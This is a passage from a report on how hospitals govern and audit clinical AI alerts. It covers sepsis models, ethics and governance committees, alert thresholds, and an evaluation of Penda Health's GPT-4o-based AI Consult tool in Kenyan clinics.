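The case for local review is that a tool's performance depends on where it runs. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that a model can look successful when tested on one population and then fail on another, and uses the Epic sepsis model as its example. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that results may also depend on a hospital's staffing and training, and on the age and experience of the people using the tool. A central laboratory could test the software thoroughly without learning whether nurses on a particular ward answer its alerts.

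The argument against hospital audits is that many hospitals can't do them. Palmieri and colleagues write that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. The share is about half in Everson and colleagues' data, which cover only non-federal general hospitals. By either figure, thousands of small hospitals would each repeat the same work. Cohen worries that such hospitals will have to do without AI, even though a tool that supplies missing expertise might help their patients most. Joyce and colleagues warn of an "AI divide" between health systems.

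Small hospitals also lack data, which hiring more staff would not fix. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and the same rates of sepsis and alerts as Michigan would have about 181 patients with an alert each year, so collecting one sample of 163 would take almost the whole year. It would have 66 patients with sepsis a year. Finding the 340 needed to measure the tool's sensitivity to within five points would take more than five years, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the tool.

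Palmieri and colleagues compare vetting AI to hiring doctors. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of testing every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no equivalent licensing agency. The Biden administration favoured a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms for everyone. The Trump administration opposes this, and critics fear that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors.

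The comparison with doctors is a good one, but it also shows the limits of central review. A hospital still has to notice if one of its licensed surgeons has unusually many complications. Similarly, a shared laboratory could test a model's accuracy, compare its errors between groups of patients and check each new version, but the hospital would still have to choose a threshold, count its alerts, see how staff respond and investigate patients who were missed. Most of these tasks take few resources, but finding the missed patients takes more.

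Hospitals may also have to start using AI before they can govern it well. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, by Tian, Zhao and colleagues, follows 18 months of AI use at a large hospital in Hebei, China. It argues that governance standards often assume abilities that hospitals develop only by running the tools and dealing with the problems. WellSpan Health, which mainly serves rural and small communities in the United States, began five years ago with one tool for radiologists and now has 21. Learning through use is reasonable if the first tools are low-risk, but it doesn't justify starting with a sepsis alert that nobody can monitor.

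### The power to refuse

Even with staff and data, an audit achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on its findings. Nearly 70% of health-system finance chiefs reported having an AI governance structure in 2025, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. But a governance committee may not have the power to stop anything.

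CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 US hospitals, has a committee that can audit the alert volume of clinical AI tools. Its 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the office responsible for the organisation's mission, and they have rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Daniel Barchi, the chief information officer, recounts in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* that the committee dropped a vendor of software that writes notes from conversations with patients. During contract renegotiations, the vendor couldn't meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data.

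This is real authority, and CommonSpirit used it against an existing supplier. But that dispute was about data, and the 17 rejections were of proposals. Neither shows that the committee would notice if a tool already in use produced too many false alerts. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools on a dashboard. Auditing every tool each quarter, using one sample of 761 charts per tool drawn from all 150 hospitals combined, would take about 73 full-time reviewers. Many of the 260 tools probably never send clinicians alerts, so the task is smaller than that, but a committee of 25 people with other jobs could not do it without ranking the tools by priority.

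Authority can also be unclear when several bodies share it. In the government's survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a committee specifically for predictive AI, and 56% named the decision-support committee or a similar one.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that before launch, hospitals name two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology, and a separate team to oversee them. The hospital should also agree on which results would lead it to pause the tool and what staff will do while it is off. This last step is easy to neglect, but a ward that has relied on a deterioration score for three years may no longer have another routine for spotting the same patients.

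During its 18 months of AI use, the Hebei hospital had to suspend one of its AI-supported services until it settled who had the authority to approve updates.

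## What can ethics committees judge, and what can they not?

*Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) estimated from a national survey that 97% of US general hospitals have an ethics programme, which may be a committee, an office or a few designated people. Nearly any hospital worried about its alerts could therefore ask an existing programme for ethical advice. The value of the advice would depend on how often the programme's members meet, what training they have and what information reaches them.

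### What clinical ethics committees do now

Clinical ethics committees mostly deal with individual patients, such as when a patient refuses treatment or a family disagrees about care at the end of life. They also teach staff and review policies. In the survey by Danis and colleagues, 41% of hospitals had ethics staff on other hospital committees, and in 18% the ethics programme led large quality improvement projects. Those projects are probably the closest most programmes come to an audit.

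Few cases reach ethics committees. *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which the median hospital had three ethics consultations a year. The paper's own study covers Israel, where the law requires ethics committees and gives them binding powers over a few matters, such as treating a competent patient who refuses. From 2019 to 2021, 42 Israeli committees met an average of 3.9 times each, or little more than once a year, and 13 of them never met. They had met even less in the previous three years, so the pandemic doesn't explain the low numbers.

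Some committees meet much more often. *The Performance of the Ethics Committees in Teaching Hospitals* cites a 1998 survey of Pennsylvania hospitals in which 53% of committees met monthly and another 20% met every three months. Meeting frequency matters because alert volume can change within weeks, as it did when sepsis alerts surged in early 2020. A committee meeting monthly could have discussed that surge while it was happening, but one meeting quarterly might have heard about it only afterwards.

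Many committee members also lack training in ethics. In Israel, 55% had none. *The Structure of Clinical Ethical Decision-Making* (2024) surveyed leaders at one large US hospital system and found that most facilities had active committees with members from several professions. But only 29% of the 132 respondents reported continuing education for members, and 13% reported a formal orientation (Kusterbeck, 2024, *Many Ethics Committees Lack Formal Process for Education, Orientation*). More than half were unsure how their hospital resolved ethical dilemmas. The training figures cover only ethics, and a member with that training may still never have seen an alert log.

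Committees mainly see cases that someone refers to them. A nurse might refer a dispute like Hart's, about whether to give fluids because of an alert. But if a patient with sepsis never sets off an alert, the case is unlikely to reach the committee because there is no alert to dispute. None of these surveys reports whether ethics committees receive alert counts, override rates or samples of missed cases. There seems to be no published example of a clinical or research ethics committee auditing a hospital's alerts, so any claim that they can do it well is a guess.

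### Why a research ethics committee may never see the tool

Research ethics committees are more used to reading about data and methods, and they can refuse to approve a study, but they review only research. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), quotes a definition of research that covers systematic collection or analysis of data "with the intent to generate new knowledge". A hospital that buys and switches on a sepsis model is trying to treat patients, and it will probably describe a later change to the model's alert threshold as quality improvement. Companies often describe their own tests as product development, and WHO notes that ethics committees may agree that such work is outside their remit.

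Hospitals shouldn't assume that a change is safe because it is exempt from research review. A hospital that lowered the alert threshold on half its wards, chosen at random, and published the results would probably need a research committee's approval. A hospital that lowered the threshold on every ward and measured nothing probably wouldn't, even though it would expose more patients to the change and learn less from it. Still, research committees shouldn't review every threshold change, because that would delay fixes to bad alerts.

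Research committees also have limited time. Among these sources, only *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* reports how often they meet, and it is old and covers just 12 committees. Seven met monthly, and most of the others met less often or when needed. WHO mentions one health-record company that had 60 clinical uses of AI in development over 12 months. A committee that met monthly would have to consider five at each meeting to review them all in that time.

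### What the World Health Organization recommends

WHO's main criticism of research ethics committees is that they review AI studies too early, before the studies start, while problems such as bias often appear later. Committees are supposed to review studies again at intervals, but often don't because they lack the resources. Many members are volunteers, and few know much about AI, so a review can turn into box-ticking. WHO gives the example of a sepsis model, evidently Epic's original one, that a company released widely before independent researchers exposed its errors.

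The report advises institutions to give committees more money, staff and training, and to appoint patient representatives and members who understand AI. Committees could ask researchers for a risk assessment, a description of the data behind the tool and the results of any tests for bias. Countries with little AI research could set up one specialist committee or share one with neighbouring countries.

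WHO also says ethics committees should keep monitoring a study after approval, even when they can't fully review it again, and should share the work with regulators, data access committees and perhaps new kinds of review body. These suggestions are sensible but vague, and WHO itself calls them a starting point. None of them mentions alert volume, so a committee could follow them all and still approve a tool without asking how many alerts each nurse would get. It could fix this by adding one question to the application form that asks for the expected number of alerts per clinician per shift and a date for reporting the actual number.

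New Zealand has a review process closer to what a hospital would need. A national group reviews proposals to use AI tools in the public health system, and an internal laboratory can test the tools for accuracy and bias on local data. The group considers ethical, clinical, Māori and patients' perspectives alongside technical ones. One proposed algorithm would predict whether a patient would die within six months, which is one of the conditions for assisted dying there. According to WHO, the algorithm was feasible and potentially accurate. The group had concerns that an accuracy test couldn't have resolved: who would see the prediction and when, and whether doctors would come to rely on it without realising. WHO doesn't report whether the group also counts alerts once a tool is in use.

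### Working through a threshold

An audit can establish how many false alerts a hospital gets for each case it finds, but not how many are acceptable. Two hospitals with identical data could reasonably choose different thresholds. The silent test of Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham provides real data that a committee can use to debate what is acceptable.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
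|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters flagged | 88 | 212 | 124 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 18 | 24 | 6 or 7 |
| Flags per case caught | 5 | 9 | about 19 |

The last column matters most. Each extra case caught with the lower threshold requires about 19 extra flags. Someone who wants the lower threshold could cite its overall figure of nine flags per case, but that figure includes the 18 cases the hospital would already catch with the higher threshold.

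The committee then needs to know what those flags would achieve. Suppose each takes a nurse ten minutes. The lower threshold would use about 21 more hours of nursing time per 1,000 encounters. Some of the extra sepsis patients it caught would already be receiving treatment. At Michigan, only 22% of the sepsis patients whom the older model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. If the same share applied here, the lower threshold would help one or two more patients per 1,000 encounters, with about 15 hours of nursing time for each. If prompt treatment saved one in 20 of them, each life saved would take about 300 hours of nursing time.

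Most people would probably accept that extra work, which is less than two months of one nurse's time. But the alerts may do more harm by taking nurses away from other patients or by making staff less responsive. If the extra alerts cut the staff's response rate by more than a quarter, the lower threshold would help fewer patients overall. A committee could reasonably recommend trying it on a few wards for three months and restoring the old threshold if the response rate fell by more than a quarter. A committee advising a hospital already short of nurses could also reasonably decide against the trial.

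Several of the inputs are factual, and an ethics committee shouldn't guess them. Analysts can count the flags, time the responses and read charts to find out how many patients were already receiving treatment. The committee's job is to decide what the hospital should do with the results, and to notice when an important number is missing.

### Who does the work, and who gets missed

The people who ask for a lower threshold often don't have to answer the extra alerts. A sepsis specialist may want to catch more cases, but a ward nurse usually has to check the patients. An ethics committee could ask whether the nurses had a say and what other work they could drop. It could also suggest sending the alerts to a dedicated team, as RWJBarnabas does. Other patients are also affected if they wait longer for pain relief while their nurse checks a false alert, and they are unlikely ever to know the reason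 for the delay.

A single threshold can also affect groups of patients differently. In the Boston study, the sepsis model's false alerts were far more common among older patients, and its alerts were right more often for younger ones. This suggests the hospitals could detect more sepsis in younger patients without many more false alerts, perhaps by lowering the threshold for that group.

Whether that would be fair is debatable. One view is that patients with the same score should get the same response, and another is that patients with sepsis should have the same chance of being found, whatever their age. A hospital that only tries to find the most cases per alert might achieve neither. Analysts can work out how many patients each policy would miss, but not which kind of equality matters more.

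### Is it fair to blame a clinician for one override?

If a doctor responds correctly to 99% of alerts, the chance of at least one mistake in 300 alerts is about 95%. A hospital that sends that many alerts can expect mistakes even from its best doctors, so overriding a correct alert isn't enough to show that a doctor was careless.

A better test would be whether a careful colleague with the same alerts and patients that day would probably have done the same. The investigator would need to see all the alerts from that shift, including how many were false and how similar they looked. The one correct warning is obvious in hindsight, but it may have been the fortieth message in the same format.

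This doesn't excuse every override. A doctor who sees that a dose is 39 times too high should stop, however many useless warnings came before. But in the UCSF case, the hospital was also responsible for software that made advice to ignore alerts seem sensible.

For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups in 2025 with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including doctors, developers and patient advocates. The participants disagreed about whether the clinician should take full responsibility when AI leads to an error in care.

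The argument for holding clinicians fully responsible is that they see the patient and make the final decision. If nobody in particular is responsible, people may check less carefully. But blame can also make people too obedient. If a hospital punishes staff for overriding a correct alert but not for following a wrong one, the nurse is safest following every alert. Hart's patient would then have received fluids that her kidneys couldn't clear.

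A clinical ethics committee is well placed to help because hospitals already ask it to review policies. It could recommend that every investigation of a missed alert also examine the alert's false-alarm rate and the decision that set its threshold. A hospital that knew staff were ignoring half of its alerts and did nothing should share the blame.

### Four proposals for reform

The least disruptive proposal is to train existing committees. Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training* suggests that hospitals offer basic courses built around case examples. Most of the staff surveyed wanted to train during working hours. A hospital could use one of its own decisions about an alert threshold as a case.

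Some evidence suggests that training makes ethics services busier. In a German survey, *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 41% of hospices with a trained ethics consultant had at least six consultations a year, compared with 23% of those without one. But hospices that already care about ethics may be more likely to train someone. Paz and colleagues also link training to more active committees, although their adjusted estimates are too imprecise to show an effect. Even if training does make committees more active, it wouldn't give them access to the alert data.

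Alan Cossitt, a hospital chaplain who has also developed neural networks, proposes a separate technology ethics committee in The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees*. It would ask whether the hospital should use a tool at all, whether the tool is biased, and how the hospital would detect unintended consequences. The last question is nearly a request for an audit. Cossitt is right that existing ethics committees seldom address such questions. But many hospitals already have an AI committee and a decision-support committee, and a third committee could make it even less clear who can switch off an alert.

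It may be simpler to put an ethicist on the AI governance committee. Michael Zimmer, who directs a technology ethics centre at Marquette University, wants ethicists involved from the start of development and purchasing, as Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools*. He gives the example of sepsis tools, which could worsen inequalities if nobody tests them on different groups of patients. He says ethicists would have to learn how AI systems work, though they needn't become computer scientists. Participants in the Texas focus groups suggested putting bioethicists on the teams that develop the tools. That could help with choices that a hospital can't easily change later, such as how the model defines sepsis.

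Hospitals don't always think of inviting ethicists. The American College of Healthcare Executives recommends an AI committee to ensure "adherence with ethical standards", and lists clinical, technical, legal and patient representatives among its members, but no ethicist. Relias Media's *Is Organizational Ethics Part of Ethicists’ Role?* describes a similar problem, that leaders may discuss other big decisions, such as closing a hospital, without the ethicist present. A single ethicist on a large committee may also have little influence. This proposal still seems the best suited to alerts, because an AI committee is the most likely to have both the data and the power to act on it.

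*Are Ethics Committees Effective?* (2024) describes how Wellstar and the Cleveland Clinic's Ohio hospitals replaced their ethics committees with professional ethicists and networks of interested staff. At the Cleveland Clinic, ethicists had to consult 13 committees to update a policy, and some met only quarterly. Nurses often couldn't attend because meetings were at 7 a.m. or noon. The ethicists now ask the network for volunteers and form a small group for each task.

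This should be faster, but the hospitals risk losing experienced members who valued their committee, and the article gives no measured results. The network may be the most useful part for alerts. The Cleveland Clinic trains "ethics ambassadors" to recognise ethical problems on their own wards. If nurses in that role also reported alerts that took them away from patients, the AI committee would hear about harms that don't appear in its logs.

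## Do the findings hold for alerts written by language models?

Most of the evidence so far is about alerts from fixed rules, bedside monitors and numerical risk scores. A language model can write an alert about almost anything in a patient's notes. AI Consult is the best-documented tool that does this. Penda Health built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision.

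The first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which checks every visit in the background.

### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

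*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, in which the health record sends the visit's notes to the model each time the clinician moves on from one of five sections: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and medicines. Penda had considered checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

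The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow is a passive alert, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is an interruptive alert, shown as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert that prompted Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

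A hospital changes a sepsis score's alert threshold by changing a number. AI Consult's threshold consists of written instructions and examples in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the patient's notes. In early testing, too many red alerts were about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. For instance, Penda now instructs the model, in the prompt for clinical notes, not to give a red alert for a missing sexual history when the patient has a mild sore throat.

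Written thresholds can contradict themselves. The published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint with no recorded oxygen level or breathing rate as yellow in one place and red further down. Nobody can tell from the prompt how often the model will return each colour, so Penda would have to test it on real notes.

Testing also exposed a loop of repeated pop-ups. If a red alert about vital signs appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the half-written notes to the model. The model could then return red because the notes were incomplete, and acknowledging that alert would start another check. Penda fixed this by no longer letting an acknowledgement trigger a check. The fault was unrelated to the model's medical knowledge, and an audit that judged only the content of alerts could have missed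 it.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The difference is apparently due to transposed digits and is too small to matter.

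Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March, errors were less common with AI Consult, by 32% for history-taking, 10% for choosing tests, 16% for diagnosis and 13% for treatment. At that rate, the tool would prevent one treatment error in every 14 visits.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). Such disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one, so the records probably did improve. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

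Red alerts also became less common in the AI group. At the start, 45% of that group's visits had a red output the first time the model checked one of the sections. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red output, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

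Clinicians probably learned both to give better care and to write notes that prevent or clear alerts. Notes in the AI group grew from about 500 characters to 600, and a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by documenting something they had already done. Penda also showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues', which encouraged them to clear alerts in either way. When Korom's team had two language models rate the same kind of records, the models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have adapted to being assessed by a language model.

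The physicians' ratings also provide a check on the colours. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of a visit, grouped by the last colour the model gave that part.

| Part of the visit | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

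The colours are informative for treatment. Errors were twice as common after red as after green, although physicians still found errors in a third of the treatments marked green. The colours were no use for tests. Penda might lose very little if it stopped showing red alerts about tests, but few visits ended with one, so it should check a larger sample first.

### The randomised trial

A later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested whether better records led to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. These included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong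 prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ones favour the tool. The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, so the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group.

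NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds of failure, but the share of patients whose treatment failed did not decrease. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a small benefit remains possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

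The experts again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so better reasoning may change few outcomes. This explanation is plausible, but the result would be the same if the tool had improved the notes more than the care.

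### An audit of 1,000 red alerts

The trial also included one of the largest published audits of alerts written by a language model. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians assessed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

| What the panel assessed | Verdict | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| | Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
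| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| The clinician's response | Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| | Followed it partly | 573 |
| | Did not follow it | 232 |
| Whether the response was justified | Justified | 284 |
| | Not justified | 716 |

The experts rated 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. Clinicians refused the advice outright in only 232 decisions, so they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. In many cases the experts presumably thought that following only part of the advice wasn't enough.

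Reviewers often agree with clinicians who override rule-based alerts. They judged about half of the overrides appropriate in Nanji's outpatient study, and about 60% in the inpatient one. These results don't show that clinicians are more often right to dismiss a rule-based alert than one written by a language model, partly because the rule-based studies assessed only overrides, while the 71.6% for language-model alerts covers every response, including full acceptance.

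Another difference is that the experts judged whether an alert was safe and appropriate, not whether it was important enough to interrupt anyone. Advice to record a child's breathing rate can be safe and appropriate without justifying an interruption. The 91.8% is therefore not a positive predictive value and can't be compared with the 12% for the first Epic sepsis model. The clinicians differed too. A hospital doctor who dismisses a drug warning may know things about the drug that the rule doesn't include, while a clinical officer may be dealing with an unfamiliar disease.

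The largest problem is that the experts judged the response from the record, using the same notes as the model, while the clinician had seen the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that suggests how much this can matter. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

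Academic physicians who read a sample of the records preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

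This is good evidence that a language model can make a record look better to reviewers without making the plan better for the patient. It doesn't prove that the Kenyan experts were wrong, because the Nigerian study used a different tool and an examining physician can also make mistakes. But an auditor who only reads records could approve a tool that improves only how the records look. A clinic could ask a second clinician to examine a small sample of patients before either clinician sees the model's advice.

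### What carries over from older alerts

Clinicians' attention is still limited. If 35% of visits start with a red output, a clinician who sees 30 patients in a shift will get pop-ups in ten or eleven visits. UCLA doctors responded least on days when they got more than roughly that many alerts. Some clinicians at Penda complained of alert fatigue in the survey at the end of the 2025 study. Visits in that study also took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference that would add about 1.7 hours over 30 patients. But in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may not be inevitable.

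Penda's experience also supports the idea that alert volume alone doesn't determine how people respond. Clinicians left far fewer alerts unresolved after Penda made the tool faster, started coaching and began sharing individual results. The number of visits with a red output fell much less over the same period.

A threshold written in words works like a numeric one, so more lenient instructions produce fewer alerts and miss more problems. Frequent checking also multiplies false alerts, as it does for a score that recalculates every 15 minutes. In the 2025 study, the AI group received 155,450 responses, or about 7.5 per visit. If each response had a 5% chance of being a false red, and these errors were unrelated, nearly a third of visits would have at least one. Errors on the same patient are probably related, which would lower the figure, but a clinic still can't judge the burden of false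 alerts from the error rate of a single check.

Overrides are just as ambiguous. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a visit that ended with a red alert unresolved could mean that the clinician never saw the alert, didn't read it or had a good reason to disagree. In the first weeks, some advice arrived too late because responses were slow, and red alerts did not appear reliably. One infant with low oxygen died during this period. The model had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. In other cases the clinician was probably right to disagree. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting everything.

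### What changes for an auditor

With a fixed rule, an auditor can compare the number of alerts with the number of patients who qualify for them, such as two-year-olds due a lead test. A prompt doesn't provide a list of qualifying patients for this comparison. The auditor can still count red outputs per 100 visits for each section of the record, but an unexpected change in that rate is harder to explain because it could come from the patients, the clinicians' notes, the prompt or the model.

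Running the tool silently for some clinicians, as Penda did, provides a comparison group. If red outputs rise in both groups, clinicians' reactions to the alerts are unlikely to be the reason. But silent running raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in the group without access to the tool. The model had returned several red outputs about the need for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Korom's team judged the death potentially preventable. A committee that approves a silent test should decide in advance whether anyone will watch for emergencies.

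Wording also varies, so two alerts about the same missing test may share no phrase, and the auditor can't group them by name as with a drug warning. The advice can also change as the clinician adds information, and one Penda clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment. To judge an alert fairly, the auditor needs the exact notes the model received and the exact text it returned. The logs that Obong’o and colleagues analysed for the tool's first version recorded which type of advice a clinician had requested and how they rated it, which is enough to measure use but not to establish whether the advice was right. Penda later stored the model's inputs, its outputs and the final notes, which makes a proper audit possible. An auditor can also run the same notes through the model 20 times and count how often the alert's colour changes.

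The range of subjects is a harder problem. Before AI Consult, Penda used fixed rules for some common conditions. Together with other improvements, these rules raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they didn't cover most of what a clinician sees. AI Consult covers nearly everything, including problems nobody thought to test. If a subject accounts for 1% of alerts, an audit of 385 randomly chosen alerts would include only about four on that subject, too few to show whether the advice is dangerous. The auditor should therefore take extra samples from high-risk groups, such as infants and pregnant women. The auditor also has to measure sensitivity separately for each important condition, because the tool covers many conditions.

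Even the trial's audit covered a small part of the tool's output. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day. If every clinician used the tool and 35% of visits produced a red alert, a sample of 1,000 red alerts would cover less than three days. If 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, as in the trial, the clinics would get about 15 such alerts a day. The sample is large enough to estimate that rate well, but it can't be used to identify which future alerts will be unsafe or inappropriate.

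### When the model changes underneath the tool

A health system that uses a language model through another company may not control when the model changes. This can cause confusion, as in the two Penda studies. Both describe the second version of AI Consult and name GPT-4o. But the first study used the August 2024 release, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), while Agweyu and colleagues say the trial used the one from May 2025. The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, so either the first patients had a different model or "May 2025" refers to something other than the release date. The results of the first study may therefore not describe the tool used in the second.

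The trial team recorded every revision of its prompt. An audit also needs the exact model release logged with each alert. As in the AEGIS procedure, Penda could test each new prompt or model on a fixed set of past visits before clinicians use it, counting both red outputs and missed errors. Perhaps no one outside Penda will require this test, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

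GPT-4o is now several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues expect its successors to reason better. A tool built on a current model might well give unsafe advice less often than the trial found. But a clinic that upgrades still has to measure alert volume again, because a more capable model may detect more problems and return more red alerts under the same instructions.

### Persuasive advice

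A drug-interaction warning usually names two drugs and a risk. AI Consult writes about the particular patient, gives a reason and recommends what to do. This detail can help a clinician check the advice, but it can also make bad advice convincing.

The strongest sign of automation bias comes from an audit of the first version. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 of that version's responses. Made-up or inaccurate content was uncommon, at 3.4%. In one case the model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Clinicians followed 58% of these at least partly, but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

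This gap may not mean that bad advice is more persuasive. When the researchers re-examined the harmful responses that reviewers had called major, most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" this advice by leaving the notes alone, while following beneficial advice usually meant changing something, so inertia probably explains some of the gap. Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37.

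The second version can give false reassurance by showing a green tick, which is still dangerous, so auditors need to sample green visits and accepted advice as well as red alerts. The Nigerian results support this, because health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

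Clinicians' ratings can't replace this review. Obong'o and colleagues report that 99.5% of the ratings for the first version were positive. The rating period included the three months in which the physicians found 7.8% of responses potentially harmful. The two figures cover different mixes of responses, because the safety audit looked only at the longest type of advice, which accounted for 15% of uses. Clinicians chose a short summary 61% of the time, so the audit's results may not apply to the advice most of them were reading. A hospital whose tool has several prompts needs a separate sample for each.

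### Using language models to filter alerts

A language model can also reduce alerts from an older tool. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, published in 2025, describes a system that combines the COMPOSER sepsis score with a language model. The system uses only the score for clear cases. When a patient's score is close to the alert threshold, the language model reads the notes and assesses whether sepsis or a similar illness is more likely. This reduced false alarms, and the system performed about as well in live use as it had on past records. Using the model only for uncertain cases also reduces computing costs.

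This is a sensible use of a language model, because the notes may contain an explanation that the score doesn't account for. But patients near the threshold can benefit from an alert, as the Stanford study of the Deterioration Index found. Suppose 1,000 patients near the threshold trigger alerts, and 100 of them have sepsis. A filter that removes 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones would raise positive predictive value from 10% to 33%. It would also suppress 730 alerts, ten of them for patients with sepsis. An auditor who read a random 100 of those 730 would have nearly a one in four chance of finding none of the ten.

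Other filters learn from how clinicians responded to past alerts. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, cites evidence that such models can accurately predict which warnings have low value. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and the review calls for trials to show that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones. Such trials are needed because a filter trained on clinicians' responses in Nanji's outpatient study would learn to suppress kidney alerts as readily as allergy alerts, even though most of the kidney overrides were wrong.

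*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, also from 2026, describes a safer approach, in which a system identifies false allergy alerts by looking for evidence that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. An auditor can check that evidence in the record. According to the paper, studies of language models had not yet used an individual patient's data to decide which alerts to suppress. This kind of filtering is therefore less developed for drug alerts than for sepsis.

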